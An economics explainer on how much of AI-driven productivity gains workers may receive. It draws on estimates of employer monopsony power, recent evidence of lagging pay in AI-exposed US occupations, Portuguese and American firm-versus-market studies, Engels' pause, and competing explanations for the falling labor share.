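Caldwell and colleagues collected estimates of φ from 73 studies. The median is 1.9, the mean is 3.0, and half of the estimates lie between 1.2 and 3.7. Azar and Marinescu report a somewhat higher range of 2 to 6 and a markdown of 15% to 50% of the wage, or 13% to 33% of the marginal revenue product.

| φ | Wage as a share of p | Markdown as a share of p | Markdown as a share of the wage |
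|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 66% | 34% | 53% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 20% | 25% |
| 6 | 86% | 14% | 17% |

Estimates of φ depend on the method. Experiments that varied pay at random give an average of 2.0. Studies of firms whose product demand changed give 4.1, perhaps because those firms changed their recruiting as well as their pay. φ also rises over time, since people need months or years to find another job. Caldwell and colleagues cite research in which φ was between 1 and 2 in the short run and between 4 and 6 in the long run. Many experiments last only weeks, so they probably overstate employers' power over several years. The long-run figures are the better guide for a lasting change such as AI, and they imply a markdown of 14% to 20%.

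Even a reliable estimate of φ is not enough to predict what workers receive. An employer with a low φ may pay more than the formula predicts because of a minimum wage or a union contract, or because its managers think people work harder when they are paid well. Caldwell and colleagues therefore distinguish having monopsony power from using it. An insurer that pays generously today to keep up morale could stop doing so after a change of management without losing all its clerks.

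### The objection that firms would be too profitable

Kline takes seriously the objection that employers would be far more profitable than they are if they kept a quarter or a third of what their workers produce. In a simple model where labor is the only cost, a labor share of 60% leaves a profit margin of 40%. But estimates of pure profits, meaning profits after investors have received a normal return on capital, are around 8%.

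The labor share gives another reason to doubt the lowest estimates of φ. Caldwell and colleagues predict it by multiplying the fraction of p that workers receive by the percentage by which output grows when a firm uses 1% more labor, which economists put between 0.63 and 0.81. If φ is 3, the predicted labor share is 47% to 60%, and they consider the lower end of that range too far below the actual share. If φ is 6, the prediction is 54% to 69%, which fits better.

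Kline gives several reasons why the profits might not appear. The simple model ignores what firms pay for machines, energy and materials, and its assumption that φ is constant may be wrong. Letting φ fall as wages rise helps only partly. In Kline's calculations, which are set up to match a pass-through elasticity of 0.1, profit margins still range from 17% to 80%. With φ = 6, getting the margin down to 30% requires φ to fall by about a quarter for each 1% rise in the wage.

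Hiring costs are the more promising part of the reply. A firm that has to pay to find and train each new worker compares the wage with p minus that cost, so a researcher who leaves the cost out will overstate the markdown. At the office, a clerk brings in $22,500 a year more than the clerk earns. With clerks staying five years on average, hiring would use up $18,000 of that gap each year if replacing a clerk cost a full year's pay, but only $1,620 if it cost 9% of a year's pay. Studies of small innovative firms found that one more recruit costs just over a year's earnings, while a California survey found an average replacement cost of 9%, so nobody yet knows how much of the puzzle hiring costs explain.

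Using US Census data that link workers to employers, Talesara and Wickard find that firms keep adding staff for years after a good shock, even while the wage increase fades. They explain this with a model in which workers hear of other jobs only occasionally and employers protect them from ups and downs in pay. Workers deciding whether to move care about what a job will pay over many years, which this year's raise predicts poorly. In the model, the average wage is marked down by 8.3%. The usual method, which treats the response to a shock as if it were φ, would give a markdown of as much as 26% with the same data.

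This result comes from one model and depends on how that model represents workers' dislike of risk. Still, the profit figures and the long-run estimates are both more consistent with markdowns well below a third. A markdown of 10% to 20% seems the most plausible for a typical employer. For a clerk with a marginal revenue product of $112,500, that is about $11,000 to $22,000 a year.

### What has happened to pay and quitting in exposed jobs

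If AI raises p and doesn't change φ, pay should rise. If AI also makes it harder for workers to leave, pay can fall even though they are more productive. Suppose φ at the office drops from 4 to 3, so the wage falls from 80% to 75% of p. The AI tool then has to raise p by 6.7% to keep salaries at $90,000. If it raises p by only 5%, to $118,125, the most profitable salary for the office is about $88,600.

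In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) looked for signs of such a change in the United States after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They scored occupations by AI exposure, the share of tasks a language model could do or speed up, and fixed the scores in advance so that later events could not affect them. They compared how pay changed in more and less exposed occupations. They limited the study to office-based industries such as finance, information and professional services, and adjusted for how easily each occupation can be done from home.

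The wage data come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and cover 431 occupations from 2018 to 2025. The comparisons are between occupations in the same industry and year, so a bad year for banking as a whole would not distort them. Before 2022, pay followed similar paths in occupations more and less exposed to AI. By 2025, median hourly pay in an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure was 4.9% lower, relative to one at the 10th percentile, than it would have been if the earlier pattern had continued. The gap was 6.7% in 2024. There was no detectable difference in employment.

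Azar and colleagues compared occupations within the same firm, using a database built from online résumés and job postings that runs to June 2026. For the same difference in exposure, pay for new positions was 10.8% lower by 2026, and advertised pay was 8.7% lower. Starting pay responds before average pay because employers can offer newcomers less without cutting anyone's salary.

The losses were largest in junior positions, where starting pay was 7.5% lower by 2026. It was 3.2% lower in mid-level positions, and the estimate for senior positions was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Age does not explain the pattern, since junior workers over 40 lost at least as much as those in their twenties.

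Workers in exposed jobs also moved less. The share who went straight to another job each year fell by 2.8 percentage points more at the 90th percentile of exposure than at the 10th, a difference equal to more than a quarter of the earlier share. Moves out of work did not change significantly. People in exposed occupations were keeping their jobs but finding fewer better ones. Worse outside options would produce this pattern, and would also explain how pay could fall without a loss of employment.

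### Whether employers gained power

Azar and colleagues measured employers' power more directly by estimating how strongly pay affects whether workers leave. Comparing pay with departures could mislead, since a firm may raise pay because people are leaving. So they predicted each firm's pay in one group of occupations from what it paid in others. They then doubled the resulting elasticity to approximate φ, a common shortcut that assumes pay affects recruitment as much as it affects departures.

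In the most exposed fifth of workers, φ fell from about 10.3 before ChatGPT to 5.9 afterward. In the least exposed fifth, it fell from about 3.7 to 2.7. φ fell more for the most exposed workers but was still highest for them, which means employers had gained power over these workers but still had less power over them than over any other group.

These figures do not explain the difference in pay between the two groups. Under the wage formula, with productivity unchanged, the drop in φ would lower pay by about 6% in the most exposed fifth and about 7% in the least exposed fifth, because the same change in φ lowers pay by a larger percentage when φ is already low. If employers' power were the only cause, exposed workers would not have fallen behind. A more likely cause of the gap is weaker demand for the tasks that AI can do, which would show up as a lower p. Azar and colleagues say that their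 results do not require a separate increase in monopsony power, since falling demand would also leave workers with fewer offers.

The general fall in φ may also have a cause other than AI. The earlier period includes the hiring boom after the pandemic, when American workers were unusually ready to quit for better pay, and the boom ended soon after ChatGPT appeared. The study adjusts for changes in how often people in each occupation leave their jobs, but this does not remove a nationwide change in how much leaving depends on pay. The extra drop among workers exposed to AI is harder to explain this way, and it is the best evidence so far that AI weakens workers' position.

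The wage results have limits too:

- Exposure is not use. A highly exposed occupation may hardly use AI, and the study does not observe which firms adopted it. The pay gap was more than twice as large in groups of jobs where at least one worker listed AI skills on a professional profile, which suggests that use matters. But it was also there in groups where nobody did.
- The database estimates most starting wages from job postings, salary websites, visa applications and a government survey. If that estimation went wrong in exposed jobs, it could create a false decline. Advertised wages, which employers post themselves, fell as well, so this is unlikely to account for the whole result.
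- The size of the effect in the official data depends on how the researchers weight occupations. Without the weights that make exposed and less exposed occupations more comparable, it shrinks by nearly three-quarters, though it stays negative.
- The study compares groups of workers with each other. If AI raised or lowered everyone's pay, the comparison would miss it.

Workers who listed AI skills started on 8% to 9% higher pay than similar colleagues who did not. A clerk who learns the new tools may therefore gain even while clerks' pay as a whole falls behind. But people who list these skills may differ in other ways, so a clerk who takes a course may not earn the same premium.

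### How AI could give workers more options

AI might also raise φ. A clerk could use an AI assistant to search every opening within commuting distance, estimate what each employer pays and draft the applications in an evening, so more clerks would know of a better job when their office cut pay. A survey by Caldwell and colleagues cites research showing that people whose former coworkers are at growing firms tend to quit more often and earn more, presumably because they hear about openings. The survey also describes a model in which employers take larger markdowns when more of their workers are wrong about what they could earn elsewhere, so an assistant that corrects such mistakes would help even the clerks who never move.

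Easier job search has a limited effect on employers' power, though. Amazon Mechanical Turk is a website where people do small tasks for pay and can switch to another task in seconds. When researchers offered workers there randomly chosen rates for labeling images, φ was only about 0.1, so these workers were not very sensitive to pay despite their easy access to other work. And if attachment to particular jobs is the main source of employers' power, as Caldwell and colleagues think, a better search tool removes only a smaller part of it, because workers like the clerk with the ten-minute commute already know about other jobs, such as the one at the insurer across town.

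Employers can use AI as well. In Kline's model, the office has to pay all its clerks the same because it can't see what each of them could earn elsewhere, so a clerk whose best alternative pays $80,000 receives $90,000. If software could predict that figure from the clerk's address, work history and past job applications, the office could offer $80,000 and still fill the post. It would also hire more people, because it could pay one newcomer more without raising everyone else's salary. Clerks like this one would lose much of the extra $10,000.

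The best evidence that φ can rise quickly comes from the American labor market after the pandemic. Employers were competing hard for staff, low-wage workers became more likely to quit badly paid jobs, and many moved to firms that paid better. Pay inequality fell between 2021 and 2023. φ rose because more employers wanted to hire, without any new search technology. If AI leads firms to compete for clerks in the same way, clerks' pay could rise by more than their own employer's gain would suggest. So far, though, workers in the occupations most exposed to AI are changing employers less often.

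## What changes when every firm becomes more productive at once?

The studies of patents and export orders measured how pay changes when one firm gains an advantage over its rivals. An insurer with an AI tool keeps that advantage only until the other insurers in town buy the same tool. Using an elasticity of 0.1 from firm-specific shocks to forecast AI's effect on pay assumes that a market-wide shock affects pay in the same way. It usually doesn't, because a market-wide shock also changes what workers could earn elsewhere.

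### How the clerks' other offers change the result

*How Responsive are Wages to Firm-Specific Changes in Labor Demand?* (Garin and Silvério, 2023), a later version of their Portuguese study, applies the same wage model to shocks that reach every firm. The table uses the model to show what a 10% productivity gain might do to the salary of a clerk who earns $90,000 and could earn $80,000 elsewhere. The premium the clerk gets for being costly to replace rises by $900 in each case, which matches a firm-level elasticity of 0.1. The changes in what the clerk could earn elsewhere are assumptions.

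| | Outside option | Premium | Salary | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | $80,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 | |
| Only this office gains | $80,000 | $10,900 | $90,900 | +1.0% |
| Every insurer gains and wants more clerks | $84,000 | $10,900 | $94,900 | +5.4% |
| Every insurer gains and needs fewer clerks | $77,600 | $10,900 | $88,500 | −1.7% |

When every insurer has the tool and wants to grow, they compete for the same workers, and the office has to match what the others pay. But if the tool does much of the clerks' work, the other insurers have fewer openings and offer less. The office can then pay less than before, even though each remaining clerk produces more.

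Garin and Silvério's model gives a formula for the difference:

market-wide elasticity = firm-specific elasticity + (outside option ÷ wage) × elasticity of the outside option

The outside option is 89% of this clerk's salary. If it rises by 0.5% for each 1% gain in productivity, the market-wide elasticity is 0.1 + 0.89 × 0.5, or about 0.54. If it falls by 0.3% instead, the elasticity is about −0.17. Studies of firm-specific shocks deliberately exclude the effect of changes in the outside option, which is potentially the larger effect for most workers.

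An insurance office that is the only one with an AI tool can cut its prices and take business from its rivals, so it will probably hire more clerks. When every office has the tool, they can all grow only if people buy more insurance. Suppose each clerk can now handle 10% more policies. If lower prices lead customers to buy 15% more insurance, the town needs about 5% more clerks. If customers buy only 4% more, it needs about 5% fewer, even if the AI takes over none of the clerks' tasks. Most of the gain then goes to customers through lower prices.

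### What happened in Portugal when whole markets moved

Garin and Silvério split the change in each exporter's foreign demand during the 2008–2009 recession into a shared part and a firm-specific part. Suppose a Portuguese shoemaker sold only to Germany, where shoe imports fell by 12%, while the average country cut its shoe imports by 20%. The shared part is the 20% fall, which hurt every Portuguese shoemaker. The firm-specific part is the 8 percentage points by which this shoemaker's demand fell less than the average.

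Only the shared part spread to pay at other firms in the same industry and municipality. A worker's pay fell by about 0.7% when demand for neighboring firms' products fell by 10%, and by about 0.3% when demand for their own firm's products fell by the same amount. The estimates are too imprecise to be sure that the two effects differ.

This fits the idea that pay follows the local market. But for people who kept their jobs, a shared shock that changed their firm's sales by 10% changed monthly pay by 0.5%, while a firm-specific shock of that size changed it by 1.3%. If shared shocks also change workers' outside options, they should have had the larger effect.

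The likely reason is that shared shocks also destroyed jobs. Some firms closed, and the people who lost their jobs rarely appeared in another one in the following years. If those people would otherwise have taken the largest pay cuts, looking only at the people who stayed understates the shock's effect. When Garin and Silvério counted people without a job as earning nothing, a 10% fall in sales caused by a shared shock lowered earnings by about 1.6%. It also reduced the share of workers with any job by about 0.7 percentage points, while firm-specific shocks had no detectable effect on employment. They conclude that shared shocks cost workers more in total, though their estimate of how firm-specific shocks affect earnings is too imprecise for a direct comparison when people without a job are included.

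The type of industry matters as well:

| Industries | Elasticity, firm-specific shock | Elasticity, shared shock |
|---|---|---|
| Workers seldom leave | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Workers often leave | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The two figures for shared shocks are close enough that the difference could be due to chance. Still, the pattern matches the model's prediction that where people change jobs easily, competition from other employers affects their pay more than their own firm's success does. A study of single firms in these industries would find that workers get nothing from productivity growth, and would miss what they gain when that growth reaches the whole industry.

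Portugal is a limited guide to AI, because these were changes in demand during a recession, not gains in productivity.

### American estimates for firms and local markets

Lamadon and colleagues used US tax records to measure how pay responds to gains at a single firm and across a whole market. They defined a market as one industry within one commuting zone, the area people commute within. When one firm's value added rose permanently by 10% relative to its market, the pay of its existing workers rose 1.3%. When the whole market's value added rose 10%, pay rose 1.8%.

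Two other estimates serve as checks on these figures. Comparing construction firms that won their first government contract at auction with firms that bid and lost gives a pass-through of 0.14. For markets that grew because their local industries were growing nationally, the pass-through was 0.17. The gap between firm and market estimates is small relative to the margin of error, but theory offers a simple explanation for it. A firm that raises pay on its own can draw workers from its closest rivals, so a 1% raise brings in 6.5% more staff. If all the firms in a market raise pay by 1%, they can attract people only from other industries or places, and each gains 4.6%. A whole market therefore has to raise pay more than a single firm does to grow by the same percentage.

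Even 0.18 is too low for a technology that reaches every market, because the estimate compares markets with one another and so leaves out any effect shared by the whole country. In the study's model, the number of workers is fixed, so if every firm in the country becomes 10% more productive, no firm can grow by hiring from another. Competition for workers instead raises all wages by 10%.

| Whose value added rises by 10% | Change in pay | Change in staff |
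|---|---|---|
| One firm | +1.3% | +8.5% |
| Every firm in one local market | +1.8% | +8.2% |
| Every firm in the country | +10% | 0 |

The wage bill rises by about 10% in every row. A single firm spends most of the increase on new staff, many of them from other jobs. When every firm tries to do this, their hiring cancels out and the money goes into higher pay. Much of the low pass-through at single firms therefore comes from how easily they can grow, so it is a poor guide to how much of a nationwide gain workers would receive.

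The last row is calculated from the model, which assumes that better technology multiplies output without changing how important labor is in production. This is a strong assumption, and AI that replaces workers would break it.

### Employers that respond to one another

In that model each firm is too small to affect its rivals. Berger, Herkenhoff and Mongey (2022), in *Labor Market Power*, study towns where a few large employers dominate. The average American local market has more than 100 firms, but its payroll is as concentrated as if it had only nine of equal size. In their model, employers' power depends on two things: how readily workers switch between employers in the same market, which they call η (eta), and how readily workers switch to another market, which they call θ. (This is a different θ from the one in the patent study.) If a firm pays a fraction s of all the wages in its market,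 its elasticity of labor supply φ is given by:

1/φ = (1 − s)/η + s/θ

Workers switch employers more readily than they switch markets, so η is larger than θ. A small firm's φ is close to η, which Berger and colleagues estimate at around ten. A firm with a large share of its market's payroll has a lower φ, since many of its workers would have to leave the market to leave the firm. It therefore takes a larger markdown.

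Suppose a town has four insurers of equal size, η is 10 and θ is 0.5. Each insurer has a quarter of the payroll, so φ is 1.7 and clerks receive 63% of their marginal revenue product. If one insurer's clerks become 10% more productive, it expands until it has about 30% of the payroll. This gives it more power over its clerks and widens its markdown, so it raises their pay by only about 4%. Its three rivals, which now have smaller shares and less power, raise pay by about 2%.

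If all four insurers become 10% more productive, each keeps its 25% share. The markdown doesn't change, so all the clerks' pay also rises 10%, provided each extra clerk adds as much value as the last. The clerks still receive only 63% of what they add, so the gain does not reduce the employers' power.

This model fits two findings that simpler models do not. Its pass-through from value added per worker to wages is 0.50, close to the 0.47 in the American patent study. It also predicts that when one employer raises pay by 10%, its competitors raise theirs by 1.1%. A study of hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs found a similar response of 1.3% at nearby hospitals. In a version of the model with many tiny firms, pass-through would be 1 and rivals would not respond. The Portuguese exporters' rivals did not respond to firm-specific shocks, but those exporters had at most 100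 employees and were probably too small for rivals to notice.

In the model, it also matters who adopts AI first. If a town's largest employer gets a lasting advantage, its share of the payroll rises and its markdown widens. This effect disappears if small insurers gain as much as large ones.

### Pay and productivity across the US economy

National productivity growth reaches many firms at once, so its history is a better guide to AI's effects than the gains from one firm's patent. At first glance, the American record looks bad for workers. Bivens and Mishel (2015) of the Economic Policy Institute, a worker-focused think tank, calculated that net productivity grew by 72% between 1973 and 2014, while the median worker's inflation-adjusted hourly compensation grew by about 9%.

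Part of that gap depends on how one measures pay. The median worker earns more than half of all workers and less than the other half. If ten clerks earn $90,000 each and their manager's salary rises from $200,000 to $255,000, average pay in the office rises by $5,000 and median pay does not change. The right measure is average pay for studying how income divides between workers and owners, and median pay for studying whether a typical worker gained.

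Pay can also appear to lag behind productivity because pay and output are adjusted using different price indexes. If household prices rise half a percentage point faster each year than the prices businesses charge, a 22% gap opens over 40 years even if labor's share of income never changes. Economists should use the same prices for both when testing whether employers passed on their gains, but workers care about household prices because those determine what their pay can buy. *The Link Between Wages and Productivity Is Strong* (2019) argues that recent evidence, interpreted with such issues in mind, contradicts the common claim that the link has broken.

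The typical worker's pay can fall behind productivity and still respond to it. *Productivity and Pay in the US and Canada*, by Greenspon, Stansbury and Summers, calls the widening gap "divergence" and a failure of pay to respond to faster productivity growth "delinkage". Suppose median pay grows one percentage point more slowly than productivity every year because of weaker unions. Pay then stands still when productivity grows by 1% and rises by 1% when productivity grows by 2%. The gap keeps widening, but each extra point of productivity growth still brings an extra point of pay growth. Greenspon and colleagues find that typical pay has diverged substantially from productivity in both countries, because pay became more unequal and labor's share of income fell.

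Stansbury and Summers found in *Productivity and Pay* (2018) that in the United States between 1973 and 2016, one extra percentage point of productivity growth was associated with 0.7 to 1 extra point of growth in average and median pay. That is several times the elasticity of around 0.1 that researchers find at single firms. They also reasoned that if technology had caused the gap between productivity and pay, the gap should have widened fastest when productivity was growing fastest. They found no substantial evidence of this in the postwar data, either for the labor share or for the ratio of average to median pay.

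EPI, the think tank where Bivens and Mishel worked, replied that small changes in how Stansbury and Summers account for unemployment substantially weaken some of their results. Accounting for unemployment matters because productivity and pay both move with the business cycle, so a researcher has to separate the effect of productivity on pay from the effect of a tight labor market.

A more basic doubt is whether the past is a good guide to AI. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on the study, praises it but answers "not yet" to its question about a broken link. The comment argues that past productivity growth was not closely tied to rising inequality, but that future growth may be. A technology that takes over office work might be more closely tied to inequality than most of what raised productivity after 1945.

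### Engels' pause

Early industrial Britain is the best-known case of economy-wide productivity growth failing to raise wages much for a long time. The economic historian Robert Allen named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory workers in 1845. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%, but someone who started work in 1780 would probably not have lived to see those gains.

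Allen explains the pause through investment. New machines made capital more valuable, so profits rose and labor's share of income fell. The people who received those profits did most of the saving, and they invested in more factories and equipment. In his account, low wages helped the economy grow by leaving more profit to invest. Once enough capital had built up, each worker had more of it to work with, and wages rose quickly.

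Critics question both the size of the pause and its cause. Estimates of real wages in this period depend heavily on which prices historians use and how they weigh bread, rent and cloth in a poor family's budget. In *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209–2004*, Gregory Clark (2005) found considerably faster real wage growth than earlier estimates had shown. Allen defended the lower estimates, but Clark's imply a much shorter pause.

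Other events also held wages down. Britain was at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, which raised taxes and food prices. England's population roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840, so many more people were competing for work. From 1815 the Corn Laws restricted grain imports and made bread more expensive. No one can observe how the machines alone would have affected wages. Even so, the episode shows a one-for-one link between pay and productivity, like the one in the recent American data, can take generations to appear.

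### How far the firm-level numbers carry over

Firm-level estimates are most useful for the period when a firm has the tool and most of its rivals do not. During that period, workers at an ordinary firm would get an estimated 5 to 10 cents of each extra dollar. After the tool spreads, the same estimates can be too high or too low.

Estimates based on productivity gains at individual firms are too low for an economy-wide gain if AI makes clerks more useful and insurers still want at least as many of them. Stansbury and Summers found that one percentage point of extra productivity growth in the US was associated with 0.7 to 1 point of extra pay growth. At a labor share of 60%, that equals 42 to 60 cents of each extra dollar of output. People who stay in the same job may wait years for gains of that size, since most of the pressure to raise pay comes from rival employers and reaches them slowly.

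If AI reduces the number of clerks that insurers need, the firm-level estimates are too high and can hide a loss. In the last row of the first table, clerks earn $88,500 at an office with the tool and $87,600 at an insurer without it, where the premium has stayed at $10,000. A researcher who compares the two would conclude that AI raised pay by 1%, although both groups earned $90,000 before AI arrived. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't cannot reveal this loss, however carefully the researcher matches them.

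In the American occupations most exposed to AI, pay has lagged and workers are changing jobs less often, which suggests that this loss is a real possibility for office workers. For them, the estimate of 5 to 10 cents is more likely to be too high than too low over the next few years. For workers whose tasks AI speeds up but cannot take over, it is probably too low, and increasingly so as the technology spreads.

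## Why has labor's share of income fallen?

American workers received about 63% of what businesses produced through most of the late twentieth century, according to *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. That share began falling around 2000. It averaged 61.7% in the 1990s and 55.5% since the start of 2020, according to S&P Global (2026), and the latest official figure is 52.7%.

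The reason labor's share fell affects what we should expect from AI. If it fell because machines replaced workers, AI could push it down faster. If it fell because firms gained the power to charge customers more or pay workers less, AI's effect will depend on how much competition remains as AI spreads. Part of the fall may only reflect how statisticians divide income between wages and profits.

### What the current figures count

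The Bureau of Labor Statistics figure covers nonfarm businesses, which produced about 76% of US GDP in 2025. It leaves out government, nonprofits, farms and the rental value of owner-occupied homes. The bureau first estimated 53.0% for the third quarter of 2026 and lowered this to 52.7% in December, mainly because it revised output upward. Revisions of this size are common. The bureau first reported a record low of 52.8% for the second quarter, then raised it above 53%.

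A second official measure divides the pay of all employees by gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country. It was 49.6% in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This measure covers the whole economy but does not count any self-employment income as pay.

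The other half does not all go to owners. DiSalvo and York, in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America’s Income*, an analysis for the Tax Foundation, split up each dollar of gross domestic income in the second quarter of 2026:

| Where the dollar went | Cents |
|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | 41.5 |
| Benefits | 8.9 |
| Self-employed people and business partners | 6.7 |
| Corporate profits after tax, interest and rents | nearly 17 |
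| Depreciation | nearly 17 |
| Taxes on production and imports | 7.0 |
| Corporate income taxes | 2.8 |

Depreciation is the cost of replacing buildings, equipment and software as they wear out, so nobody can spend it. Subtracting it from total income raises the labor share considerably but doesn't change the trend much. Platypus Economics' *No, the K-Shaped Economy Isn't Over* puts the labor share at 54% before subtracting depreciation and 64.3% after, which is still historically low.

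Taxes on production and imports, such as sales taxes and tariffs, count as part of output, although neither workers nor owners receive them. If a new tax on insurance policies adds $10,000 per clerk to what the insurance office's customers pay, value added per clerk rises from $150,000 to $160,000. The labor share then falls from 60% to 56%, even though the clerks and the owners receive the same income as before.

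Housing affects only the broader measure. Gross domestic income includes the rent homeowners would pay if they were their own tenants, about 3.6 cents of each dollar. Long (2026) reports in *The False Panic Over Workers’ Declining Share of Income* that rental income grew 92% between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries grew 68%. Many of the homeowners credited with this income are also workers.

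Self-employment distorts the narrower measure because the bureau values self-employed people's work at employees' average hourly pay and counts the rest of their income as a return on capital. If a plumber works 2,000 hours a year and makes $100,000 when employees average $40 an hour, the bureau counts $80,000 as labor income and $20,000 as capital income. If the plumber's income rises to $160,000 while employees' average pay rises to $45 an hour, the capital part grows to $70,000, even though the plumber is doing the same work with the same van. DiSalvo and York estimate that the share of self-employed income counted as capital rose from less than a fifth in 1990 to about half today.

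Owner-managers create a similar problem because they can take their firm's earnings as salary or as profit. Since the Tax Reform Act of 1986, they have often paid less tax by organizing the firm as a "pass-through", whose profits are taxed only on the owner's personal return, and taking more of the money as profit. Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2022), in *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share*, recalculated the labor share with this activity in the legal form it would have had before 1986. This removed about a third of the fall in the corporate labor share between 1978 and 2017. According to the Becker Friedman Institute summary of the research, the share fell five percentage points, from 62.9% to 57.9%, so roughly 1.6 points came from relabeling salary as profit.

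### Is the decline real?

DiSalvo and York think the headlines about labor's share are wrong. After removing depreciation and taxes, they find that employees' pay rose from about 69% of private income in the late 1940s to about 75% in the 1970s, then fell to 68.3% in 2026, which they call a round trip.

DiSalvo and York's own figures suggest that labor's share has fallen. Income that clearly belongs to capital rose from 13% of the total in the late 1940s to 22.6%, while the income of the self-employed, many of whom were farmers in the 1940s, fell from 18% to 9.1%. They cite research suggesting that self-employed income is mostly pay for work. If all of it is, labor's share fell from 87% to 77%, and more than half of that fall has come since 2000. Employees' pay returned to its old share of income only because far more people are now employees.

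The correction shrinks the decline. Since 2000, labor's share has fallen by about a sixth in the bureau's measure and by about 7% in this broader net measure.

Long makes a different objection, that higher profits have not gone to shareholders. Corporate profits after tax rose 113% between early 2015 and early 2026, but dividends and interest payments together rose only 52%, because companies kept most of the increase to reinvest. Retained profits still make shareholders richer, though, which weakens the objection.

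### One formula for the competing explanations

Economists' explanations differ in which part of the following formula they think changed:

labor share = ε × (1 − markdown) ÷ markup

Here ε (epsilon) is the percentage by which output grows when a firm uses 1% more labor. If the firm could sell the extra output at the old price, its revenue would grow by ε%. A firm with pricing power has to cut its price to sell more, so its revenue grows by only ε% divided by the markup, the ratio of price to the cost of one more unit. Workers receive what is left of that extra revenue after the markdown.

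At the insurance office ε is 0.75, the markdown is 20% and the markup is 1. Each of the following changes takes its labor share from 60% to about 55%:

| | ε | Markdown | Markup | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.75 | 20% | 1.00 | 60% |
| Software does more of the work | 0.69 | 20% | 1.00 | 55% |
| The office gains power over its clerks | 0.75 | 27% | 1.00 | 55% |
| The office gains power over its customers | 0.75 | 20% | 1.09 | 55% |

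National totals look the same in all three cases, so researchers need data on individual firms, prices and investment to tell them apart.

### Cheaper capital and automation

Karabarbounis and Neiman argued in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014) that the falling price of equipment, especially computers, explained about half of the worldwide decline in labor's share. Their argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly firms shift from labor to capital when capital gets cheaper. At an elasticity of 1, firms buy just enough extra capital to keep their spending on capital and labor in the same proportion, so labor's share doesn't change. Above 1, they buy more than that, and labor's share falls.

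Suppose capital becomes 25% cheaper relative to wages. With an elasticity of 1.25, about what Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated, the insurance office would use 43% more capital per clerk, and its labor share would fall from 60% to 58.3%. With an elasticity of 0.6, it would use 19% more capital per clerk but spend less on capital relative to wages, so its labor share would rise to 62.7%.

Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor are below 1. Oberfield and Raval estimate it at 0.5 to 0.7 for American manufacturing, which would mean that cheap computers raised labor's share. The return on capital also doesn't fit well with the idea that cheaper equipment lowered labor's share. If firms had bought more equipment, the extra income would be spread over more capital, which would hold down the rate of return. But JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli finds that the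 rate of return at nonfinancial corporations moved to a higher level after the pandemic, according to Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. Software and know-how missing from the official count of capital may account for some of the increase.

Automation in the narrower sense, where a machine takes over a task completely, avoids the problem with the elasticity because it lowers ε directly, even if firms are bad at substituting capital for labor in their remaining tasks. The best objection is that machines took over farm and factory work for two centuries without a lasting fall in the labor share, so something else must have changed around 2000. Acemoglu and Restrepo answer that technology used to create enough new tasks for people to make up for those it took away, and lately has not.

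### Superstar firms

The labor share can fall even if no firm reduces its own. Autor, Dorn, Katz, Patterson and Van Reenen made this argument in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020). Suppose a region has several local insurers, which pay out 65% of their value added to staff, and one national chain, which pays out 45% because its software and marketing serve millions of customers at little extra cost. Customers then move to the chain:

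| | Value added before | Paid to staff | Value added after | Paid to staff | Labor share throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local insurers | $80 million | $52 million | $60 million | $39 million | 65% |
| National chain | $20 million | $9 million | $60 million | $27 million | 45% |
| All insurers | $100 million | $61 million | $120 million | $66 million | 61%, then 55% |

The region's labor share falls six percentage points, although neither kind of firm pays workers a smaller share of its income than before. Total wages rise by $5 million, but owners' income rises by $15 million.

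Using US Census data from 1982 to 2012, Autor and colleagues found that the labor share fell most in industries where the largest firms gained the most sales. Most of the fall came from business moving to firms with low labor shares, while the typical firm's share changed little. According to Platypus Economics, Hubmer and Restrepo report a similar pattern in manufacturing and retail, and add that large firms are the ones that can afford to automate. Correcting for owner-managers' pay that was relabeled as profit strengthens the case that large firms drove the decline. Smith and colleagues found this relabeling mostly in mid-sized service firms, so the decline that remains after the correction depends more on manufacturing and very large companies.

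Liberty Street Economics compared three recessions and their aftermaths, beginning in 1999, 2007 and 2019. It found that essentially all the drop in payroll's share of output came from falls within industries, and almost none from shifts between them. This fits the superstar account, in which sales move between firms in the same industry, but it would also fit if every firm had cut its own payroll share.

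The main doubt is about why the large firms grew. In Autor and colleagues' account, customers moved to firms that were better or cheaper, and the public gained. But the sales data would look the same if the large firms had bought up their rivals or kept new ones out.

### Markups

In *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020), De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger link the decline to companies' growing market power. They estimated that the average markup at listed American companies, the ratio of price to marginal cost, rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016. The finding overlaps with the superstar account because a small group of companies with already high markups drove the increase, while the median company's markup barely changed.

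*Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (Barkai, 2020) found that the shares of American firms' output going to workers and to capital both fell, leaving a larger share as pure profit. Barkai calculated the income needed to pay for capital by multiplying the value of firms' capital by the return that investors require. Higher markups can explain why both shares fell, but cheaper capital cannot.

The estimates look too large. In the formula, a rise in the markup from 1.21 to 1.61 would cut the labor share by a quarter, say from 60% to 45%, but the actual fall was much smaller. De Loecker and colleagues counted mainly the direct costs of production, and companies have shifted spending toward marketing and management. When James Traina added those costs, most of the increase in markups disappeared. Barkai's figures depend heavily on interest rates, which were very high in the early 1980s and made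 capital look expensive and profits look small. Karabarbounis and Neiman started from the 1960s and found that the same method makes pure profits look large then too, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies gained their market power recently.

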